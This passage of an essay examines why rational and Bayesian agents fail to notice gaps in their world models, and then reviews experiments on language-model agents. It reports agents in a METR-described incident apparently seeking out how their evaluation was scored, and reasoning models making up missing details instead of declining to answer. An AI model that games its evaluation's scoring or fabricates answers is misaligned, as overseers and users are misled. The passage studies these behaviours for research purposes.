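A rational decision to stop is also provisional. When the factory program drops the new supplier at a margin of two, it still has a credence of 1/17 that the supplier is good. If it later learns that the daily chance of the factory closing has fallen from 10% to 1%, the right margin becomes three, and it should place another order. But if it had rounded the 1/17 down to zero to save memory, it would be certain that the supplier was bad, and no change in the costs or stakes would give it a reason to try again.

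## Wrongly believing that nothing is missing

The factory program that dropped its new supplier knew what information it lacked, and it would have placed another order if the factory had seemed likely to stay open longer. The program whose gearboxes are being stolen isn't looking for thieves, and no change in the costs or stakes would make it start, because it assumes that only machines and parts could explain the problem.

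Neither program is investigating, so the two may look alike from outside, but only the one that dropped the supplier considered investigating and decided against it. The other does not meet the premise that the agent recognises the gap in its world model. An agent can fail to recognise a gap because it gives the truth a credence of zero, leaves it out of its hypotheses, ignores the data that would reveal it, or lacks the concept needed to state it.

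### Credences of zero

Bayesian updating works by multiplication, so it can never raise a credence of zero, but it can quickly raise a very small one. In the factory, each unexplained shortfall multiplied the odds of "something else" by fifty. A program that started with a credence of one in a million would have a credence above one half after four shortfalls. If it started at one in a trillion, it would need eight.

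The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a credence of zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He named this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He wrote that a credence in it can be as low as one in a million, but someone whose credence is zero will still not believe it if astronauts bring back samples.

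The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. An agent usually breaks it by rounding a small credence down to zero to save memory, or by never thinking of a hypothesis at all, rather than by deliberately assigning zero. All of these have the same effect on its updating. An agent also can't give a positive credence to every exact value of a quantity such as a supplier's delivery rate, because there are too many values, but it can still approach the right value by giving a positive credence to every range of values, however narrow.

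In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian agent has a credence of one that its beliefs will converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi stress that the agent's prior must cover the truth. They write that, for a Bayesian agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed" before the agent can come to know it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses Doob's theorem in a proposal for making AI systems safer, which also requires the true theory to start with a positive credence.

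Gelman and Shalizi point out that an agent whose prior leaves out the truth still believes that the theorem applies to it, and assigns zero credence to ever seeing the data that would lead it astray.

### The best of a bad set

An agent with a misspecified model, which leaves out the truth, can still become extremely confident. Suppose the factory program again starts by assigning equal probability to a supplier delivering 80% or 20% of its orders, but the supplier delivers 60%. After 60 deliveries and 40 failures, deliveries lead by 20, so the odds favor 80% over 20% by 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The program is now almost certain that the rate is 80%, even though its records show a rate of 60%.

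In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk described how an agent's credence generally concentrates, as evidence accumulates, on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth. The closest hypothesis is the one that makes the observations least surprising on average, with surprise measured in bits. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions under which this happens when the observations depend on one another in complicated ways.

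Berk's agent only watches, but Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that also act, so their mistakes affect what they see next. In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. Scores average 0, and about two thirds fall between −1 and 1. The second score doesn't depend on the first or on what the instructor says.

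The instructor believes that the second score will equal the first, plus some effect of her remark, plus random noise. She wants to learn how large the effects of praise and criticism are. Her model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose she starts by praising everyone who scores above 0 and criticising everyone who scores below. The students she criticises average −0.80 the first time and 0 the second, so she concludes that criticism raises scores by 0.80. By the same reasoning, she concludes that praise lowers them by 0.80. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described flight instructors who drew this conclusion.

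She now has a reason to criticise good work as well, but false remarks harm her reputation. Suppose a false remark about a score of s loses her twice the size of s. She expects criticism to gain 1.60 more than praise, so she criticises everyone who scores below 0.80. If she then re-estimates the effects from her latest students, her threshold rises further and settles at about 0.88.

At that point she criticises 81% of her students. From her records, she concludes that criticism raises scores by 0.33 and praise lowers them by 1.43. The difference of 1.76 makes 0.88 the best threshold given what she believes, so results from further students only confirm her beliefs. Her false criticisms lose her about 0.26 per student, with no benefit. If her reputation mattered less, she would criticise more students, and if it didn't matter at all, she would criticise everyone.

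She praises some students and criticises others every week, and sees every result, unlike the program, which stopped learning about its new supplier when it stopped ordering from it. Esponda and Pouzo emphasise that an agent with a misspecified model can stay wrong even if it keeps experimenting.

Not every such error does harm. Suppose someone earns 200, pays no tax on the first 100 and pays 40% on the rest, so her tax is 40. If she fits a straight line to the tax due at incomes near 200, she will find that each extra 1 earned adds 0.40 in tax. She may wrongly believe that this rate also applies to her first 100, but she will still work the right amount. If she instead thinks of tax as a fixed share of income, she will believe that she pays 20% on any extra earnings, and she will work too much. Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example, in which one mistaken taxpayer chooses the best level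 of effort and another works too hard. An agent that chooses well despite its mistake has no instrumental reason to correct it until something changes its choices.

### Data that the agent ignores

An agent can also have the evidence it needs and not look at it. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) gives the example of a patient who often takes a cold medicine. She thinks she knows that she rarely recovers quickly without it, so she only pays attention to her recovery time when she takes it.

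Suppose that 60% of her colds clear up quickly whether or not she takes the medicine, but she is certain that only 10% do without it. A quick recovery is worth 50 to her, and the medicine costs 5. She counts her medicated colds and correctly finds that 60% clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 50 percentage points, which is worth 25 to her, so she keeps buying it. She sometimes runs out and could count her unmedicated colds for free, but she sees no point because she believes she knows what she would find.

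A smaller mistake would have been easier to discover. If she had thought that either 40% or 60% of her colds would clear up quickly without medicine, its benefit would have been either 10 or 0. Whether to pay 5 would then have depended on which percentage was right, so she would have started counting. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, larger and more costly errors may be more stable than small ones in many settings.

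"Channeled Attention and Stable Errors" calls an error "attentionally stable" if the agent could go on forever without noticing anything that was far more probable under the truth than under its own model. The paper isolates the effect of attention by assuming that the agent can see what every option would have yielded and look up any past data it considers useful. Even then, errors that leave out a relevant factor tend to be stable. Errors that add needless distinctions tend not to be, because the agent keeps collecting data on those distinctions and finds that they make no difference.

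People discover some of their errors by accident. A man who wrongly believes he has a cure for baldness will eventually notice that he is still bald, but he may never notice that his cold remedy doesn't work, because colds end without treatment.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that people notice some things that their models treat as irrelevant, and that anyone would notice a mushroom cloud. But in a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counting passes in a film of a basketball game often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. A pattern spread over many unremarkable events is even easier to miss. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a study that found that seaweed farmers in Indonesia persistently neglected the size of the pods they planted, although their own harvests contained the data they needed to choose a better size.

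### Lacking the concept

The patient could state the question she doesn't ask, but *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) considers agents that can't. One of its examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who was having a house built. It had never occurred to him that city regulations might rule out the driveway he had planned, which is different from considering that possibility and giving it a low credence.

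Economists usually describe an agent's uncertainty by listing every state the world might be in and saying which of them the agent can't rule out. Dekel and colleagues showed that such a model has no room for Hart's kind of ignorance. They started from three requirements:

- An agent that is unaware of a possibility doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that it doesn't know this.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular possibility.
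- An agent that is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Hart is unaware of the driveway rule. Then he is unaware of his own unawareness, so he doesn't know that the statement "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the rule" is true. But this statement is true in every state of the world, because an agent never knows of such unawareness. In the usual models, an agent knows whatever is true in every state. Hart would therefore both know the statement and not know it, so these models can't contain an agent like him.

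The problem comes from using one list of states for both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) proposed a more general model in which agents can be unaware of things. Some philosophers have since argued that the usual models can represent certain kinds of unawareness.

An agent that decides by the value of information can't estimate the value of answering a question it can't think of. It won't look for evidence of a hypothesis it has never considered, even though it hasn't judged that hypothesis impossible.

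An agent can be unaware of a particular thing and still know that it is unaware of something. Dekel and colleagues point out that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She could not have named the disease or tested for it, but she could have expected medicine to discover new diseases and kept records of patients whose symptoms fitted none of the known ones.

### A belief that the agent never tests

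An agent can have the right hypothesis, give it a positive credence, pay attention to all its evidence, and still never discover its mistake. Suppose it passes a closed door every day and thinks that opening the door has a 99% chance of gaining 10 units of utility and a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000. Opening it has an expected utility of 9.9 − 10,000, or about −9,990, so the agent walks past. It learns nothing about what is behind the door by walking past, so its credence in disaster stays at 1%. If the door is safe, the agent gives up 10 units a day for the rest of its life.

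This agent knows that it is uncertain, and by its own credences it is right not to open the door. But it can't discover by acting on those credences that the 1% was far too high. It would open the door only if the credence fell to about one in 100,000. A test from a safe distance might help, but it would have to be very accurate. If the test always recognised a safe door but missed a dangerous one once in a hundred times, an all-clear would lower the credence only to about one in 10,000, which is still too high for the agent to open the door.

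Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that the same thing can happen to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no computer could run. AIXI gives a positive credence to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. So if the world is computable, AIXI gives the truth a positive credence, and its model is not misspecified.

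Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any routine that a computer could follow. The prior assigns most of its credence to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome "hell".

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the routine earns 1/3 on average, and the agent's credence in hell is 99%. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 0.01, even if it earns the maximum reward in the remaining 1% of cases. The agent therefore keeps to the routine. As long as it does, it observes the same things in the hellish environment as in the ordinary one, so its credence in hell stays at 99%. It would try something else only if it came to expect less than about 0.01 from the routine.

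For example, AIXI might be rewarded for each digit it correctly predicts in a series of ones and zeros. With a dogmatic prior, it could forever follow a routine that is right a third of the time, although guessing at random would be right half the time. It would still learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it never tries.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environment. The proof doesn't cover an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the prospect of hell doesn't deter it. Leike and Hutter also exclude a class of environments in which no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead.

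They regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, and no engineer would choose one on purpose. But they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior for AIXI. A real agent could acquire a similar belief from a false warning about a disaster that nobody survives, since it could disprove the warning only by risking the disaster.

### Whether rationality requires overconfidence

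Doob's theorem implies that even an agent whose prior covers the truth must have a credence of one that it will converge on the truth. Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this makes a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory, because the agent can't doubt its eventual success even on problems where failure is typical.

Suppose an agent reads an endless string of ones and zeros and has to judge whether the string eventually becomes all zeros. It starts with a credence of one half that it does. It expects the digits to look like coin flips, either forever or until the endless zeros begin. If the zeros are coming, it gives a probability of 2^(−n/10) that they start after the nth digit.

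After 50 mixed digits ending in a 1, the agent's credence that all the remaining digits are zeros has fallen to about 3%. Twenty zeros in a row then raise it above 99.9%, and a single 1 brings it back below 1%. If the string continues with ever longer runs of zeros, each followed by a 1, the agent will become almost certain of the wrong answer infinitely many times.

The agent gives a credence of zero to the set of strings that would defeat it, even though the string could always continue in a way that defeats it, whatever digits have come so far. In a standard topological sense, a typical string defeats the agent. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Belot makes a similar criticism of Bayesian forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A Bayesian forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated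 in the long run, but typically she won't be.

Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the certainty comes from an assumption Bayesians can drop. This assumption, countable additivity, requires the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. It rules out, for example, a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, where each ticket has zero probability of winning but one must win. Without this assumption, Doob's conclusion can fail, and a Bayesian may doubt her own eventual success.

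This kind of humility has a drawback. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) finds that some agents that drop the assumption can approach certainty in a false hypothesis. Such an agent can't tell whether the hypothesis it is becoming certain of is true.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, rejects Belot's topological standard of what is typical. Under that standard, the proportion of ones in a typical string of ones and zeros never converges. An agent that based its expectations on this standard would have to hold extreme opinions about such proportions before seeing any data, so it would not be modest. The paper proposes instead that rival opinions are modest if shared evidence can bring them together.

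That seems a fair objection to treating typical strings as probable. But Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Cisewski and colleagues attribute stronger conditions to Belot than he needs. One can deny that rationality should oblige an agent to be certain of success without claiming that failure is likely. Weatherson (2015) accepts the charge against agents with a single credence in each claim, but argues in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* that it doesn't apply as neatly to agents that use a set of credences. Those agents face dilation, in which free evidence can leave them worse off.

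Belot restated his charge with a series of coin games in *Edenic Orgulity*, and the technical side of the dispute continues in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026). The dispute may matter little in practice, since no real agent reads an endless string, and Belot himself sees no special problem for working statisticians. But an agent that took Doob's theorem as a guarantee would have no reason to check whether its prior met the theorem's conditions.

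### Reserving credence and forcing exploration

An agent can apply Cromwell's rule to hypotheses it hasn't thought of by keeping some credence for "something else". This worked for the factory program only because the program made a good guess at how probable a shortfall would be if "something else" were true.

Leaving some credence for the possibility of being wrong also doesn't guarantee that the agent will investigate. Suppose the patient gives a one in 10,000 chance that her medicine is useless, and expects to catch 100 more colds. Finding out that it is useless would save her 500, so checking is worth 0.05 to her on average, and she won't count her unmedicated colds if counting takes more effort than that. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues note that in their model, an agent with even the slimmest credence in the truth would eventually discover it. This follows from their assumption that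 such an agent attends fully to anything that might ever prove useful.

Reserved credence does not help the agent at the closed door. The agent already gives 99% credence to the truth, and the 1% it gives to disaster is enough to stop it.

A designer could instead make an agent explore whether or not it expects to gain. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a version of AIXI with added exploration that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013. Whatever prior it starts with, its average performance approaches the best possible in the situations it finds itself in. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that had fallen into a pit with no way out would meet it, as no other action would bring more reward. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. If the agent at the door is right about the 1% chance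 of disaster, and its designers make it open 100 such doors, it has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

Exploration can also fail when the agent misinterprets the results. Suppose the instructor gives honest remarks to nine students in ten and tosses a coin to choose her remark to the tenth. If she looked only at the coin-toss students, she would see that those she criticises do no better than those she praises, and she would learn that her remarks have no effect. But her model gives her no reason to treat these students separately, so she pools all her students and still estimates that criticism raises scores by 0.72, compared with 0.80 before.

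### Checks from outside the model

Gelman and Shalizi distinguish the scientist from the Bayesian agent she uses to analyse her data. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, but the scientist needn't be. She can treat its conclusions as those of an assistant who may have misunderstood the task. They think she should test the whole model by checking whether it would produce data like hers.

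This test is decisive for the supplier that delivered 60 orders out of 100. If the delivery rate were 80%, a result this bad would happen only about four times in a million. The program's updating couldn't detect the problem because it only compared 80% with 20%, which fits even worse. A program that ran the outside check could reject both rates without having a third rate to replace them.

Whether such a check finds an error depends on what it measures. The instructor's predictions are right on average for both the students she praises and those she criticises, so a check of averages would find nothing wrong. But she also believes that, among students who get the same remark, someone who scored one point higher the first time will score about one point higher the second time. If she plotted the second scores against the first, she would see no relationship. She could notice this without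 the concept of regression to the mean, but she couldn't yet explain it.

Other agents can raise a question that an agent hasn't considered, as well as answer it. A city official could have made Hart aware of the driveway rule just by mentioning it. Someone who had already opened the door could report that it was safe. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues think this is why organisations value a fresh perspective. A newcomer who doesn't know how quickly colds clear up will count all of them, including the ones the patient ignores. In another of their examples, the economist Steven Levitt found that a bagel seller had been setting the wrong prices, using only the data the seller already had.

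This remedy works best when the other agents don't share the error. Ten copies of the factory program would all overlook the thieves. An agent also has to be willing to believe what others tell it. If its credence in thieves is zero and a watchman reports seeing some, it will conclude that the watchman is mistaken or lying. Delegating can make matters worse if a manager asks an assistant or an algorithm only the questions she already considers relevant, because she is then less likely to notice that she is asking the wrong ones.

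Competition doesn't reliably eliminate misspecified agents either. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when misspecified inference could become established in a rational society, focusing on cases where an agent's success depends on how others act. An error can then benefit the agent that makes it. For example, a firm that overestimates how well it would do in a price war may scare off rivals, whereas a better-informed firm would have had to share the market with them.

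### What greater intelligence would change

Greater intelligence helps most with ignored data. If counting colds took a thousandth of the effort, even the patient's 0.05 might justify it, and a machine that can read all its records in a second has less need to decide beforehand which ones matter. More intelligence can also enlarge an agent's set of hypotheses and help it invent concepts, so it is less often misspecified or unaware. But the agent could never be sure that it had thought of everything, and a real agent, unlike AIXI, can't consider every computable world.

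Better calculation cannot correct a credence of zero, because even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would keep it at zero. To recover, the agent would have to do something other than update, such as run an outside check and discard its prior if the check failed. A capable agent might well do this, but it would first have to doubt its own model, which a strict Bayesian does not do.

Better reasoning doesn't remove a dogmatic prior either, because AIXI already reasons as well as any agent could. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a bad enough prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages performance over all computable environments. A defender of the claim could reply that such an agent isn't intelligent, if intelligence means skill at achieving goals. That is fair when the prior protects a bad routine. But a dogmatic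 prior can protect any computable routine, including one that performs superbly at everything it attempts and never opens a certain kind of door. Observers could infer the agent's skill from its successes, but they would learn nothing about the beliefs that keep it from opening those doors.

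## What language-model agents do about gaps and errors

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions such as running a command or opening a file. The model receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Researchers can give such an agent a task it will do badly unless it fills a gap in its knowledge or repairs an error, and watch what it does.

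### What would count as evidence

The claim is about what agents do to achieve their goals, so an experiment supports it only if the agent seeks knowledge or repairs an error because its task requires it, without being told to. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet this standard because its designers told it to improve itself.

An agent that leaves an error alone may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but not try. Researchers can often find out which by pointing out the error and asking the agent to correct it. It is harder to tell why an agent does correct its errors. The task may require it, or training may have rewarded checking so often that the agent now checks everything. If the agent corrects errors for instrumental reasons, how much it investigates should vary with the stakes and the effort required, but it needn't if the agent checks out of habit.

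*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for curiosity, under which an agent must keep a model of what it is investigating, improve that model through observation, use it to choose actions and retain it for the whole task. The paper argues that present agents only vary their actions at random. An agent can seek knowledge for instrumental reasons without being curious, but it still needs something like this model to estimate the value of information.

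Language models' reports about their own behaviour are a poor guide to what they do, so a model's claim that it always checks its work is weak evidence that it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports about their own tendencies with their behaviour. Three leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than six smaller models did. When the leading models could see the test questions, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so they seem to have learned how AI assistants behave in general.

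### An early test

Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, gave agents a Linux command line and tasks that agents do better if they first learn or repair something. They varied the number of hints about noticing the problem and about solving it, and ran ten attempts with each combination. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are from attempts without hints.

In one knowledge-seeking task, the agent had to answer questions about the computer it was running on, such as what happened every five minutes and how large a file could be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on each of the six graded items in three to nine of its ten attempts. GPT-4o found the file-size limit nine times, but succeeded on no other item more than twice.

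In another version, the agent had to explore until it thought it understood the system, and only then got the questions. GPT-4o could find the file-size limit when it knew what to look for, but in this version it always declared its exploration finished without finding it. It succeeded on only one of the six items, twice. The agent was told to explore in both versions, so even the successes don't show that an agent would seek knowledge without being told.

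The repair tasks come closer to the standard. In one, the agent had to multiply two large numbers using a calculator script with a bug that made its results obviously wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never repaired the script or gave the right answer, although it did both every time when given the fullest hints. GPT-4o repaired the script twice but gave the right answer five times, so at least three times it got the answer without repairing the script. That is reasonable for an agent that needs the answer and won't need the calculator again.

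In another task, the agent had ten simulated minutes to solve ten multiplication problems, and each of its messages used up a lot of that time. The agent could make itself faster by turning on an option in a settings file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never turned the option on and never finished in time. When Fronsdal and Lindner told it to turn the option on, it did so in every attempt. It was able to change the setting, but it may not have been able to work out that it needed to. Because noticing a problem is also an ability, it is hard to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do.

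The agents also had general instructions to consider, before each action, what they were still uncertain about and how they could reduce that uncertainty. Fronsdal and Lindner found that such instructions raised scores by 5 to 20%, depending on the task. This help makes the agents' failures more striking and their successes less so.

### Answers left lying around

The models in MISR are now about two years old. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a similar way in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, either as a file in its working directory or as a command described in the help text. They then counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or called it.

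The experiments used three sets of tasks: command-line work (Terminal-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), and everyday jobs such as managing email in simulated apps (AppWorld). The ranges below cover three models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning), with ten attempts at each task.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent came across the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used it |
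|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The gpt-oss-120b agent completed only 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the solutions and 55.9% with them, so it often failed even though a working answer was available. An agent that can already do the task has little reason to open the solution file, but that doesn't explain these failures. Training against cheating may lead a model to leave such files alone on purpose. This may explain some of the results, but probably not all of them, since prompts that told agents to explore first also raised scores on the original tasks, which had no solution to find, by 2.57% on average.

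Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of discovered Terminal-Bench solutions that it used from 18% to 46%, but on AppWorld the share stayed near zero. Giving agents a special tool for editing files improved their scores but made them less likely to look at the solutions. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with such a tool start using it without first examining their surroundings. Even with the best combination of settings, agents ignored the solutions in most attempts.

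Training on a narrower range of tasks made the agent better at its usual approach but less likely to find another. A version of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks completed 44.2% of them at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on a wider range of tasks. But it used the solutions in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the other version, and with ten attempts at each task it completed 65.8% of them, compared with 69.0%.

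Some recent agents seem to look for information that nobody asked them to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in a July incident seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. If METR is right, the claim predicts this kind of behaviour, because the scoring determined whether the agents succeeded. But METR is inferring motives from one incident, and long training on scored tasks could also have given the agents a habit of looking for the scoring.

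### Correcting their own errors

A model that says 1 + 1 is 3 may not correct itself, but it will often correct the same error in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used this contrast to test whether models fail to correct their errors because they lack the ability or because they don't use it. Tsui inserted an error into either the user's message or the model's own reply, kept everything else the same, and let the model continue.

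He measures how much of a model's ability to correct errors disappears when the error is in its own reply. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in 30 when the error is its own, its "blind spot" is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. The average across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and 448 problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. Two commercial models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

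Training seems to be the main cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, in the example answers that developers use to train models. In most of the ordinary collections, the typical example had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without further training, reduced it by 89.3%. Several reasoning models most often begin with such a word when they continue from an error, so this failure may be much less common in newer systems.

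Tests with planted errors may exaggerate how much of a model's ability to correct errors goes unused. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, and may not have known enough to catch the rest. Planted errors can be easier for an agent to recognise than its real errors, which tend to be the ones it finds hard to see.

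### Admitting that a question has no answer

An agent has to recognise a gap before it can decide to fill it. Suppose someone asks a model how much of a drug to give their dog. They say the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but not what the dog weighs. A good reply would ask for the weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 questions in *AbstentionBench* that a model shouldn't answer outright, for reasons such as a missing detail, a false assumption or the lack of a known answer. They tested 20 models, using another model to judge whether each reply held back from a definite answer. The judge was right in 88% of a sample that people checked.

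Larger models were hardly any better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. On average, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often. Training models to reason made them worse at this. Two reasoning models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize when a problem can't be solved, but fail to decline to answer it.

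A plausible explanation is that this training rewards correct final answers to solvable problems, so a model never gains by declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that telling models to decline when appropriate helped, but they doubt that this gives models the ability to reason about uncertainty.

The newest results are more mixed. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research findings. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions offered the option "I abstain from answering", and each model answered each version three times.

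Replacing the right answer made models abstain more often by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The change was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). But the models differed widely in how often they abstained when the right answer was available. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did 0.2% of the time, and Astra did 63.0% of the time. Terra and Sol must therefore have chosen a wrong answer at least 89% of the time when there was no right one.

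Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the right answer is available, but abstaining is sensible for a model that doesn't know the answer. Such a model also can't tell when the right answer has been removed, so a small change in abstention between the versions may partly reflect ignorance of obscure findings. Astra's results fit this reading. It gave the right response, which includes abstaining when it should, 54.1% of the time. This was the highest score, but a model that always abstained would get 50%. Astra's score and abstention rates imply that when the right answer was available and it chose an answer, it was right about nine times in ten. It seems to have had a fair idea of which answers it knew.

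Sol, Terra and Astra are at opposite extremes, even though all three come from OpenAI. This suggests that abstaining depends heavily on what developers train a model to do when it is unsure. The test always offered the option to abstain, so it doesn't show whether a model would admit ignorance without being invited to.

### Exploring before settling on a choice

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of a reward, like a row of slot machines. Even an ideal agent will sometimes settle on the worse option, as the factory program could with its suppliers, so one bad run doesn't show that an agent explored too little. To judge that, researchers have to compare the agent's choices with those of a good method over many runs.

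In an experiment reported in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a piece of work. One of the two was better at it. A standard bandit algorithm came to prefer the better one while occasionally trying the other. Over 30 runs, the language-model agents usually committed to one partner within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs that partner was the worse one.

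*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) finds the same stubbornness in a task where one option pays off 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that tries each option once and then sticks with whichever paid, choosing at random if the results were the same, will settle on the worse option a quarter of the time. When it does, it will lose an average of 24 rewards over the next 48 rounds. If it has settled on the better option, checking the other once loses it only half a reward on average. The models also explored too little when both options paid 25% of the time. Making their choices more random changed their visible behaviour but not their underlying strategy.

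Practice on such tasks doesn't necessarily correct this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes models with 7 billion parameters that were trained to play bandit games. Training raised their average reward by making them settle on an option sooner, but they also abandoned the best option too early more often than the untrained model or the best known methods did.

Other training has had the opposite effect. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) compares a research agent with and without training in how to direct its investigations. The trained version ran a test that could distinguish between competing ideas in 112 of 400 attempts, still only 28%, compared with 67 of 400 for the untrained version. It repeated minor variations that taught it little in 75 attempts, compared with 134. The judge that assessed at least some of these attempts could see their outcomes, so it may have rated the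 agent's methods more favorably when an attempt succeeded.

### From present systems to more capable ones

These experiments count against the default claim for most of the systems they tested. An agent that has just read where to find the solution to its task has a strong instrumental reason to type the one command that would show it, but most agents didn't. A defender of the claim can reply that such an agent is not very good at pursuing its goals, and that a more capable one would act on its reasons. The results don't refute this, but they give it little support, because different abilities have not improved together. More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use what it found on the command line, while reasoning training made other models less likely to admit that a question had no answer.

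Training makes it hard to generalize from these results, whether they show agents checking their work or failing to. Developers can train an agent to check its work whether or not it would have found its own reasons to, and they can train it to answer confidently even where checking would help. Future developers will train their systems differently, and a system that could change its own habits might not keep the ones they gave it. The most informative tests would keep the training the same and vary how much depends on the missing information. If an agent opened the unfamiliar file only when a mistake would be serious, its behavior would match the cost-benefit claim.

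The tasks were also short, so a more capable system with long-term goals would have stronger reasons to learn than these agents had.

But such a system could also have faults that no experiment of this kind would reveal. In each test, the researchers knew what the agent was missing because they had planted the error, removed the answer or set the odds themselves. They can't design such a test for a gap they don't know about, so an agent could pass every test and still never question an assumption it shares with the people who built it.

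## Whether the argument extends to consciousness and moral facts

A superintelligence with no experiences of its own would hear about something missing from its world model, because people constantly tell one another what their experiences are like. David Pearce argues that such a machine would have to take these reports seriously, and that what it learned would change its goals. His argument has four steps:

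1. People's reports of their experiences are something a superintelligence has to explain, even if it isn't conscious.
2. It can't fully explain them without knowing what experience is like.
3. An agent that knows what suffering is like won't be indifferent to it.
4. So a superintelligence that ruthlessly pursues some other goal won't stay ruthless.

If this is right, an agent's reasons for seeking knowledge limit both what it will learn and what it can keep wanting. Moral facts raise a separate question, because an agent might know what pain is like without thinking it wrong to cause pain, or accept a moral claim without ever having felt anything.

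### Pearce and Yudkowsky

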